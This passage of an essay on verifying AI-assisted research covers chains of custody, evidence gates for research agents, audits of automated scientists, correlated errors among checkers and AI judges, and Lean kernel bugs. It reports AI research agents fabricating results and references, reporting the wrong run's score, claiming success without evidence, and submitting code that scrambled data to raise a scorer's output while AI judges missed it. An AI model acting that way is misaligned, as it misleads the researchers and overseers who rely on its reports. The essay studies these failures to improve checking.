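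A reliable learned judge would be a counterexample to Romanchuk and Bondar's broader conclusion that better models cannot help. Suppose tests on similar problems showed that a judge passes 95 per cent of right answers and only 0.1 per cent of wrong ones, so that a pass is strong evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that even an ideal language model produces propositions and never observations, so its output always has weak status. They could reply that the support comes from the tests, because somebody observed how often the judge was right. But the same is true of a thermometer, and people still count its readings as observations. If tests can give a judge's verdicts that status, then improving the judge does help.

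The judges in Iyengar's study were far from such numbers. A system that stored one of their passes as an observation would be laundering in the sense Romanchuk and Bondar describe, and they are right that the mistake is easy to miss in the code. To avoid it, the system would only need to keep the judge's error rate attached to the verdict, as it should have kept the 0.65 attached to the diagnosis.

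Their own remedy is to label every tool as an observer, a computation or a generator, and to bar generators from supplying observations. Gettier situations can still arise, despite their claim that this removes the conditions for them, because observers and computations can also be wrong. A staff database may list an employee as being in Barcelona because nobody updated it after her last trip, and she may happen to be there again. The programmer's broken test runner would be labelled a computation.

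Laundering produces badly supported beliefs, some of which are true by luck. It is not quite a Gettier problem, because a laundered belief may well be false, and a user who knows how the system works isn't justified in trusting it.

### When luck matters

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way. Someone who uses verifiers might likewise think that Gettier's problem makes no practical difference. If a pass makes it reasonable to be 91 per cent confident in a claim, she can decide what to do with the claim without settling whether it would count as knowledge if true. Some philosophers go further and accept that people can know things by luck, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* lists under the heading "Knowing Luckily".

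Some luck doesn't prevent knowledge. A person who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns from it is lucky to have the book, but she isn't lucky that what she reads there is true. Similarly, the number theorist may have heard of the Riemann proof by chance, but that doesn't affect whether she knows the result.

Well-founded confidence seems to be enough for a single decision, but confidence can be well founded in two senses. The programmer has years of evidence that her test runner works, so it is reasonable for her to be 99 per cent sure that a program is right after it passes. But the runner passes everything, so a pass doesn't change the probability that the program is right. If 70 per cent of her programs are right, she will be nearly certain about all of them and wrong about three in ten. If "well founded" means that her confidence must fit the verifier's real error rate, then it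 already includes a condition against luck. If it means only that her confidence is reasonable given what she knows, it won't protect her from the same mistake with the next program.

Luck therefore matters most to people who reuse the method. The author who left out the 2s has a true theorem about even numbers, but anyone who borrows her definition for another theorem may prove something false about them. When Voevodsky's lemma failed, people who had only cited his main theorems were unaffected, but anyone who had adapted the lemma to a new problem would have had to start again. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a fault deep in its proof would not make the number theorist's theorem false, but it could invalidate the work of someone who borrowed a lemma from Alpöge's library.

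It also matters to people who correct mistakes. Suppose a careful colleague fixes the swapped labels in the drug trial. The script now computes 130 − 140 and reports that the drug raises blood pressure by 10. She has removed a real error but turned a true result into a false one. If she had known only that the script's earlier answer was right, she would have had good reason to think her correction was the mistake.

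## Chain of custody from claim to evidence

The colleague who corrected the drug trial's labels made its result worse because she knew about only one step between the patients and the published figure. A record of every step would have given her a chance to find the reversed subtraction too.

Courts faced this problem before computers existed. Suppose a police officer takes a bag of white powder from a suspect's flat, and months later a chemist tells a jury that it is cocaine. Her evidence counts against the defendant only if the powder she tested is the powder from his flat. So the officer seals and labels the bag, and everyone who handles it signs and dates a form. This record is the *chain of custody*. If the form doesn't show who had the bag for three days, somebody could have swapped the powder in that time, and the chemist's skill can't rule that out.

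Under a strict chain-of-custody rule, evidence counts only if someone recorded every transfer. Courts are often more lenient. In the United States, a gap in the record usually makes an exhibit less persuasive but doesn't keep it out of the trial. The lenient version suits research better because a missing record doesn't show that a result is false, though the reader has only the author's word for that part of the chain.

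### From the data to the sentence

A number in a research paper also goes through a series of transfers, mostly between programs. The table lists the usual links.

| Link | What to record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The source, the date and a fingerprint of each file | The author tests on a different version of the data |
| Code version | The identifier of the exact version that ran | The published code is not the code behind the result |
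| Environment | Library versions, hardware and settings | A forgotten setting changes the score |
| Run | An identifier, the start and end times, and the *seed* that fixes the program's random choices | A crashed run counts as a success |
| Log | The raw output, saved as the program produces it | Someone edits the results afterwards |
| Reported number | The file entry or log line it came from | The number comes from another run |
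| Sentence in the paper | Which number it relies on, and what that number measures | The author describes a cost as if higher were better |

A file's fingerprint, called a *hash*, is computed from its contents by a fixed procedure. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of the text "abc" begins ba7816bf, and the hash of "abcd" begins 88d4266f. Anyone with the file can recompute its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. If a researcher records the hash of her results file today and someone changes a figure in it tomorrow, the file will no longer match the recorded hash.

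Hashes can also protect a whole series of records. If each entry in a log includes the hash of the previous entry, a change to an old entry creates a mismatch with the next one. Git, the version control system most programmers use, links successive versions of code in this way. Someone who controls the entire log could still recompute every later hash, so the researcher should store the latest hash somewhere that person can't change it, such as with a journal.

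A *digital signature* links a file to a person. The signer computes it from the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the contents are correct. If an AI agent writes a false number into the file at the start, hashes and signatures will only show that nobody has changed the file since.

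### Tracing a reported accuracy

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gives the example of a report that claims 94.3 per cent accuracy when the metrics file, which stores the run's results, shows 76.2 per cent. The example is an illustration, not a measured case. Suppose the paper says that a model classified 94.3 per cent of 1,000 test images correctly. A reader can work backwards from that sentence:

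1. She looks for the identifier of the run behind the number. If the paper gives none, she can go no further.
2. She finds the run in the experiment records and sees that it finished.
3. She computes the hash of the metrics file and compares it with the hash stored when the run ended. They match, so nobody has changed the file.
4. She opens the file and finds an accuracy of 0.762.
5. She counts the correct answers in the raw output and gets 762, so the file summarises the output correctly.

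The chain therefore breaks between the metrics file and the paper. The trace doesn't show whether the author copied the accuracy on the training images, used a number from another run or made it up. Searching the other recorded runs for 94.3 would help to tell a copying mistake from an invention. If the author had copied the number from another run that happened to give 76.2, the paper would have been right by luck, and the trace could have shown that too.

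### How often a chain breaks

Take a chain of five links, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time. The chain breaks if at least one link fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(broken chain) ≤ 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

This limit holds however the failures are related, because the sum may overcount cases in which several links fail at once but never undercounts them. If the failures are independent, all five links hold with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so the chain breaks 4.9 per cent of the time. If the links always fail together, it breaks 1 per cent of the time. For the seven links in the table, the upper limit would be 7 per cent.

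A paper usually has many chains. If it reports 40 numbers, each with its own five links, and each link has a 1 per cent chance of failing, then on average up to two of the chains will be broken. If the 200 links fail independently, about 87 per cent of such papers will contain at least one broken chain. In practice, numbers from the same run share links, so fewer papers will be affected, but those that are may have several wrong numbers at once.

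### A gate before the run and a gate after it

Chen's system, EviBound, requires an AI research agent to produce evidence before reporting a task as complete. EviBound relies on MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning experiments and gives each run an identifier.

At the first gate, before any code runs, the agent submits a contract that names the run, the files it will produce and the metrics it will log, with a type and an allowed range for each metric. Three AI agents must approve the contract with a confidence of at least 0.7, and they reject placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the second gate uses MLflow to check that the run exists and finished, and that all the promised files are there. If the contract requires particular metrics, the gate also checks that they fall within their ranges.

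These checks would not catch the mismatch in Chen's example. An accuracy of 0.762 is within a range of 0 to 1, and the gate's procedure does not compare it with the 94.3 per cent in the report. Chen also argues that nobody can fake a run identifier without logging to MLflow, but an agent with access to MLflow can log an accuracy of 0.943 in one line of code without training anything.

Chen tried three set-ups on the same eight tasks, once each, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. With only prompts telling it to criticise its own work, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks but left no checkable evidence for any of them. With the second gate alone, Chen counts two false claims, or 25 per cent. With both gates, seven tasks passed, the first gate blocked the other, and there were no false claims. The eight tasks took 26 minutes with both gates and 24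 with prompts alone.

The drop from 100 to 25 to 0 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The agent with only prompts did not have to log anything to MLflow, so its missing evidence doesn't show that it failed to do the tasks. Chen reports that in the middle set-up the gate blocked both false claims. The first gate therefore helped by catching bad contracts before they wasted a run, not by keeping false claims out of the report.

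Eight tasks are also too few to establish a low error rate. A system that made false claims on 31 per cent of tasks would have a 5 per cent chance of making none in eight. An agent may log its work on one attempt and not on the next, so one run per task doesn't show how reliably it does so. Chen considers one run enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't.

### Tracing every claim in a paper

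Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, published in May, cover the step from the file to the paper that EviBound leaves out. Their Chain-of-Evidence standard requires a recorded chain from every claim to a source, and the kind of source depends on the claim:

- For a *citation claim*, such as "Smith showed X", the cited work must exist and be consistent with the paper's description of it.
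- A *numerical claim* must lead to a recorded output, such as a line in a log.
- A *methodological claim*, such as "we use a three-layer network", must lead to the code that does this.
- A *conclusion claim*, such as "our method beats the baseline by 5 per cent", must follow from other claims that have evidence of their own.

The research agent ScientistOne tags each factual claim with its source as it plans the paper. A program checks that the sources exist and that the main score is right. After the agent writes the paper, a verifier compares the claims with their sources again, and the agent rewrites or removes any claims that fail.

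In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1 per cent) matched the log lines in their tags. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the 80 in "80GB GPU", and Meng and colleagues found at most four real mismatches. But the check accepts any number within 5 per cent of the logged value, so if the log gives 76.2, it will reject 94.3 but accept 80.0.

Other systems don't produce such tags, so Meng and colleagues compared five systems by auditing their finished papers, code and reference lists. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer-systems research, 75 in all. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

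The auditors reran the code to check the reported scores, except on one problem whose score depends on hardware speed. They looked up each reference in scholarly databases. Language models then judged by majority vote whether the code broke the task's rules and whether the paper described the method the code actually used.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | References that don't exist | Papers whose method matches the code |
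|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Meng and colleagues warn against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the others on rule-breaking and methods, because its search procedure was a poor fit for these tasks.

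The audit found breaks at several links in the chain. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed files that were missing when the auditors reran them. One program by AI Scientist-v2 scored 26.26 with a certain system setting and 22.34 without it. AI Scientist-v2 also reported a score from a side experiment instead of its submitted solution's score in four of its papers. In one of these, the submitted solution scored 22.79 but the paper gave 25.39. A DeepScientist paper treated a metric where lower is better as one where higher is better, which made the worst result look like the best.

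The 25.39 was a real output, so it would have passed a check that only searched the records for that number. The records also have to show which run used the submitted code.

ScientistOne's lead over the other systems calls for some caution. Meng and colleagues designed the standard, the audit and the winning system, and they had to adapt the other four to tasks those systems weren't built for. People confirmed the reported failures in scores, rules and references, but nobody systematically looked for failures the audit had missed. The audit checks only that a reference exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it. All five problems come with an automatic scorer, which much of science lacks.

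The audit doesn't check conclusion claims, and the ScientistOne paper contains a false one. It states that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems, but its own results for one problem, reducing the cost of moving data between clouds, show three systems with higher costs than the human solution. The claim is wrong even if every number in those results has a perfect record. Chen's paper also contains an error, since one table reports that five tasks passed with the second gate alone and another reports six.

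### What outsiders can inspect

Readers can follow a chain only if its owner publishes the records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed what the makers of 24 research systems had released. Twenty (83 per cent) had released code and 17 (71 per cent) had released prompts, but only nine (38 per cent) had released seeds or execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what a system did. The survey counts seeds and traces together, so fewer than nine may have released both.

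One person classified all the systems. A second person classified ten of them from abstracts alone and agreed with the first about the released material 90 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs. Even if it does, someone who has the code but no trace can rerun the experiment and still not know whether that code produced the published number.

For 16 of the 24 systems, the reported results came with an explanation of how they were selected. Without one, even a reader with a complete record of a run can't tell whether it was the best of fifty.

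MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for research agents, found that coding agents of that time often reported fabricated results. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 and concluded that even leading models still fabricate results. The audit by Meng and colleagues reproduced nearly all of DeepScientist's scores but found that about a fifth of its references did not exist. These studies used different tasks and definitions, so they don't show whether fabrication has become rarer.

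### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, the chain leads from an announced result to its written proof, to the earlier results that proof uses and sometimes to a formal proof. OpenAI gave outsiders some of these links on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 machine-written manuscripts. The company put them in a public GitHub repository and grouped them into 372 families of related results, as Infobae (2026) reported. It described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof in Lean might contain errors.

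Published counts of the release differ. Three withdrawals reduced the total from 722 to 719. DeMillo and Lipton count 162 manuscripts checked by Lean, which is 22 per cent of the total, while Infobae reports that the repository gives the share of main results with a Lean proof as about 42 per cent. The two percentages probably have different denominators. If each of the 372 families has one main result, 42 per cent is about 156, which is close to 162, and a few families may contain more than one checked manuscript. On either count, most of the release had no formal proof.

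OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Reports differ on whether OpenAI or outside experts found the error. A faithful Lean version of the argument would have failed at the wrong sign.

In this case one mistake undermined three results, so it is risky to assume that failures are independent. But if people have recorded which results depend on which, they can tell what else to check when one fails. Each withdrawn manuscript now has a note explaining the gap, so a reader who finds one of the two dependent papers can learn why it fails.

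OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint and Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. Retraction Watch reports that the revisions repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and updated a citation. A clearer hypothesis can matter as much as a repaired proof to someone using a theorem, because an unclear one may lead her to apply the theorem to a case it doesn't cover.

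For each announced result, a reader can find its family, read the manuscript and see whether it has a Lean proof. She can't trace how the model found the result, because OpenAI has not released the model. The company gave only an average cost per result, equal to that of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s query about this.

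OpenAI also did not publish the problems its model failed to solve, which it says number in the thousands. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann files, argued that it should have. The failures would help readers judge the manuscripts that lack Lean proofs, because a model that attempts more problems has more chances to produce a faulty proof that looks right. A week before the release, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies disclose the model they used, the problems they attempted and the computing cost.

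Reading the manuscripts takes longer than finding them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first, which would have given readers a smaller and safer set to start with.

### A proof withheld for a month

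On 26 October OpenAI announced another result without releasing the proof. It said that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it can be constructed rigorously, without approximations. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Existence is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which the proof does not address, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

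According to the announcement, which Woit (2026) quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model produced a written proof on 9 September, and the Lean version was complete on 16 October. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before they released it. Until then, outsiders had no evidence to which they could trace the claim.

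An author who holds a proof back can still keep part of the chain by publishing the file's hash on the day of the announcement. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but once the proof is released, anyone can use it to confirm that this is the version the author had on that day.

The committee released the evidence in stages. On 10 November its members said they were satisfied with the existence proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they published about a million lines of Lean but not the written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand". On 25 November they released everything else they had received and marked each item as unassessed.

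Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defend the delay in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the statement that accompanied this last release. They say that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore set stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. They favour a short, fixed delay for such material, but accept that the group applying a delay shouldn't also set the policy.

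In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit (2026) objects that a month of secrecy left misleading claims unchallenged. He has a good case, because OpenAI had already publicised the result, so the delay held up only the scrutiny. The committee's check did find a problem of fidelity, but outsiders could have looked for such problems at the same time. Woit notes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that within hours of the Lean release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof.

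By late November outsiders could therefore inspect both the Lean code and the written proof. The significance of the result is still in dispute. The official description of the prize problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the author also establishes certain properties of the theory. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this weak kind. The released material also covers two related theories, and he calls the committee's assessments of those highly incomplete.

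### A complete record of the wrong experiment

A chain of custody shows where a number came from, but not whether the experiment tested the claim. Similarly, a signed form can show that a blood sample came from a particular driver, but not that the laboratory's test measures alcohol accurately.

One problem in the ScientistOne audit is to rearrange a table so that a language model can process it faster. The model can reuse earlier work when successive rows begin with the same text, so a program scores higher the more its rows overlap in this way. A DeepScientist program scored 0.697, and the auditors got the same score when they reran it. But the program had moved values between columns, so a person's city, for example, could end up under the heading for names. The scorer checked the number of rows and characters but not whether each value was still in the right column.

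The score had an unbroken chain of custody back to the submitted code, but the paper's claim to have found a faster arrangement of the table was unsupported because the program had scrambled the data. Meng and colleagues found the same trick in a paper by AI-Researcher and one by ScientistOne itself. Only two of the five AI judges flagged the DeepScientist paper, and one flagged ScientistOne's. Neither paper was flagged by a majority, so the audit counts both as free of rule-breaking.

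## Independent replication and second checkers

Many people would use the word "replication" for rerunning the same program, judging its output with a different scorer, or having another team work on the problem from scratch, but these checks catch different mistakes. When the auditors reran the DeepScientist program that had scrambled its table, the scorer missed the problem again, and many people would still call that a successful replication.

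### Rerun, second checker and new route

A *rerun* runs the original code on the original data again. If the authors kept the necessary records, it can reveal that a paper misreports a number or that a result depends on a lucky random seed. But it repeats every mistake in the code and data.

A *second checker* is a different verifier applied to the same artefact, as nanoda was to the Riemann proof. It can reveal a fault in the first verifier. But both verifiers receive the same formal statement or data file, so their agreement doesn't show that that statement or file is the right one.

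A *new route* starts from the claim in ordinary words and tests it with a new artefact, such as another proof or experiment. It can also show that the first artefact didn't match the claim, unless the second team copies the first team's interpretation of the claim.

In the invented drug trial, someone had swapped the two groups' labels and the script subtracted the wrong way round, so the errors cancelled out. A rerun would report, correctly, that the drug lowers blood pressure by 10. A second script, written correctly from the trial's plan and run on the same file, would report that the drug raises it by 10. That result is false, but the disagreement would lead the researchers to look for the cause. A new trial on new patients would probably give the same result as the first, so nobody would have a reason to look for the errors. It would support the claim about the drug, but not how the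 first trial reached it.

### What a second pass is worth

Suppose two checkers each accept a false claim with probability f. If their mistakes are independent, both accept it with probability f². Usually some false claims are more likely than others to get past both checkers. The correlation r measures this. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the checkers always accept the same false claims. By the definition of correlation, r = (P(both accept) − f²) / (f(1 − f)), so

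P(both accept) = f² + r · f(1 − f).

If each checker accepts 1 per cent of false claims (f = 0.01) and their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), both accept 1 false claim in 10,000. With r = 0.3, the probability that both accept a false claim is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307, about 31 times as high. If the first checker accepts a false claim, the second also accepts it with probability f + r(1 − f), or about 31 per cent. The second checker therefore reduces false accepts by a factor of about three instead of 100.

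Take a surprising claim that has a 1 per cent chance of being true, and checkers that pass 95 per cent of true claims. One pass raises the probability of the claim to 49 per cent. A second pass raises it to 99 per cent if the checkers are independent, but only to about 75 per cent if r = 0.3. (Both figures assume that the checkers reject true claims independently.)

Correlation between two checkers' errors matters more as the checkers get better. If each checker accepts a false claim with probability f, and their errors have correlation r, both accept it 1 + r(1 − f)/f times as often as they would if they were independent. When f is 1 in 10,000, a correlation of only 0.01 makes this factor about 100, and nearly all the joint mistakes come from whatever the checkers have in common.

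### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Engineers had assumed independence in *N-version programming*, in which several programmers write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978. The Airbus A310 used a form of it for some wing controls. Two programs ran on different processors, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

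Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program because a common set would have removed some of the shared faults.

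They then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the answers with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the tests. If the failures were independent, one would expect about 127 such tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. Three or more programs failed together in 704 tests, where one would expect fewer than one. In two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

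Programs written at different universities could still fail the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one program from California failed all of those too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed the same test.

Many of the shared mistakes were in parts of the problem that were hard for everybody. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which one can tell from the angle at one of the points. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame this on a poor grasp of geometry, not on the specification. About half of the faults they found affected two or more programs. The student with the most experience of this type of programming also made several of the shared mistakes.

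Two programs that fail on the same test may give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson required each program to produce 241 values per test and counted a failure if any value was wrong, so comparing outputs could still have caught some joint failures. But the final decision is only whether to launch, so two programs that both get it wrong must give the same answer.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson said that other programs might behave differently. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately.

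Their data also support using a second checker. On average, a program failed 702 times in a million tests, while two programs picked at random failed together only about 13 times. If the second program had disagreed with the first on every failure except those 13, about one failure in 54 would have gone undetected. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in 1,900.

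For very reliable programs, nobody can measure the correlation between failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Suppose two proof checkers each accept 1 false proof in 10,000. If they fail independently, both accept 1 in 100 million. To confirm with 95 per cent confidence that the joint rate is no higher than that, someone would have to test both on about 300 million false proofs and see no joint acceptance. People who rely on two checkers therefore have to look at how each was written.

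### Correlated errors among language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code reports that people are trying N-version programming again. Others ask several models to judge the same answer. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

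The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it measures how often two mistaken models will appear to confirm each other. It differs from the r of the formula, which also depends on how often the models go wrong on the same questions.

Results from Iyengar's eight judges of competition mathematics give some evidence that checkers do not err independently. If the judges had erred independently, at most about 15 per cent of the wrong answers would have passed six or more of them, but a third did.

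Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a language model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. Choosing a judge from another company is still sensible, but it may help less than a buyer expects. This is probably because companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models may all learn the same misconception.

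### Two false proofs that passed two kernels

Ramana Kumar's false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel by Chris Bailey. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the false proof because of different bugs. Lean's developers say in the notes published with the repair that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes, Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof. Nanoda inspected that part but accepted it because of its own bug. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before anyone reported Lean's. The false proof passed only the older copy of nanoda. Kumar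 thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

One of the errors that Lean's developers repaired in version 4.33.1, on 21 August, was the skipped safeguard for terms that the kernel could not classify. According to Lean's notes, nanoda accepted the same false proof. Updating nanoda to its latest version beforehand would not have helped, because both programs had the same mistake. The developers believe that Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, did not have this fault. However, Lean4Lean contained a copy of the fault behind the Collatz disproof, so neither alternative kernel was the safer choice in both cases.

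DeMillo and Lipton write that nanoda failed in the Collatz case because of "shared architectural blind spots". The release notes contradict this, though the phrase would fairly describe the August error. The type of failure determines the remedy. Keeping both checkers up to date is enough if their bugs are unrelated and people have found them, but if the checkers share a mistake, a user needs one whose author solved that part of the problem differently.

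The Collatz case also shows a limit of the formula, which is that the probability f² applies only to false proofs that arise by accident. An accidental error would hardly ever trigger two unrelated bugs at once, but Kumar's proof combined them. Suppose that each kernel independently has an exploitable bug one day in ten. Both will have one on about one day in a hundred, and on that day a determined search might get a false proof past both every time. The second kernel makes such days rarer but gives no further protection on the days when both kernels have bugs.

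After the Collatz affair, Lean's developers promised to support more independent kernels. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares proof checkers for Lean, had 36 entries in late November 2026, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The site ran them on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven entries accepted none of these, though some declined certain tests or ran out of time. The other nine wrongly accepted proofs 29 times in total. If these errors had been spread at random across the proofs, it would have been unlikely for more than three entries to accept the same one, but six did. Four of the six appear to be two pairs of closely related programs.

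The 97 proofs are not a random sample, and people wrote many of them to catch known mistakes, so the results don't give reliable error rates. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes one that uses the fault behind the Collatz disproof. An older version of Lean accepts this proof, but the current version and nanoda reject it. People writing new kernels can now use it to avoid the same mistake. Knight and Leveson gave each student a different set of tests because they realised that a common set would remove shared faults. A common set removes only the faults that somebody has thought to test for, so other shared faults can remain.

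### A-Lab's new materials

In empirical science, a second check can fail because it relies on the same assumption about nature as the first. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its collaborators reported that a robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. Computer predictions supplied the targets. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms are arranged.

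Early in 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues went through the products A-Lab had reported and concluded that none was a new material. They were a second checker in the sense used here, because they examined the lab's own X-ray patterns and did not need to make the compounds again.

They found that the automated analysis often fitted the patterns too poorly to identify a compound. They also found that the predictions gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in many real materials two elements share the same positions at random. Some of the supposedly new, ordered compounds were therefore probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

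A-Lab's software compared each product with the predicted structure, so both the prediction and the check assumed an ordered structure. If that assumption was wrong, rerunning the software on the same patterns would only have repeated the mistake. The critics did better because they asked whether a known disordered material would explain the pattern equally well.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later correction to a flagship result in autonomous materials discovery, almost certainly this one. According to the correction, "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not new to science. The correction also removes a compound that had been in the training data. It concedes much of what the critics said about novelty, but it doesn't settle which compounds the laboratory made, because a compound can be old and still be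 correctly identified. Ding and colleagues conclude that success in such a laboratory depends on reliably identifying its products.

### Can AI agents replicate research?

If AI agents could repeat research cheaply, many more papers might get a second check. The evidence so far is best for reruns.

CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper. The agent must install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. When the benchmark appeared, the best agent solved 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 its makers reported that Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool, scored 78 per cent, and about 95 per cent after they corrected grading mistakes by hand. They considered the benchmark solved.

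In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an AI agent reads one of 20 machine-learning papers and must replicate its results by writing the code itself, without seeing the authors' code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the best score at launch, 21 per cent. On three of the papers, people who held or were working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41 per cent after 48 hours. Much stronger models have since appeared, and the launch scores don't show what those models can do. A language model grades the work using detailed criteria that OpenAI developed with the papers' authors, so a high score depends on the grading model as well as on the agent.

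An agent can run a paper's code without trouble and still fail to notice that the code doesn't support the paper. REPRO-Bench, also from 2025, tests this judgement by giving an agent a social-science paper with its data and code and asking it to rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how far the results can be reproduced. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The best existing agent scored 21.4 per cent, and one that the researchers built for the task scored about 37 per cent. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also mention scores below random guessing on benchmarks of this type.

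None of these benchmarks requires an agent to work out for itself how to answer a question. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

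The original authors know where mistakes are easy to make in their own problem, which makes them good judges of a second attempt. They may also prefer their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. Still, a new approach supports a claim only if the work is sound. Agreement between these agents and the authors would have been weak evidence for the papers' conclusions, and disagreement would not have refuted them.

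Sometimes a machine seems to replicate a finding that nobody asked it to check. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that one celebrated AI discovery turned out to be a biological mechanism that a human laboratory had already established but not yet published. The result might be more interesting as a replication than as a discovery, but the model had proposed a hypothesis, not done an experiment. Its agreement with the laboratory supports the finding only if nothing in its training data or instructions had pointed to the answer.

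### What makes a second check count

Different code is the easiest requirement to meet. According to Lean's notes, some of the errors repaired in 2026 could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker, which in effect recommends using different code. But different code can contain the same mistake, as happened with Lean4Lean and with the programs by the students who forgot the case of 180 degrees.

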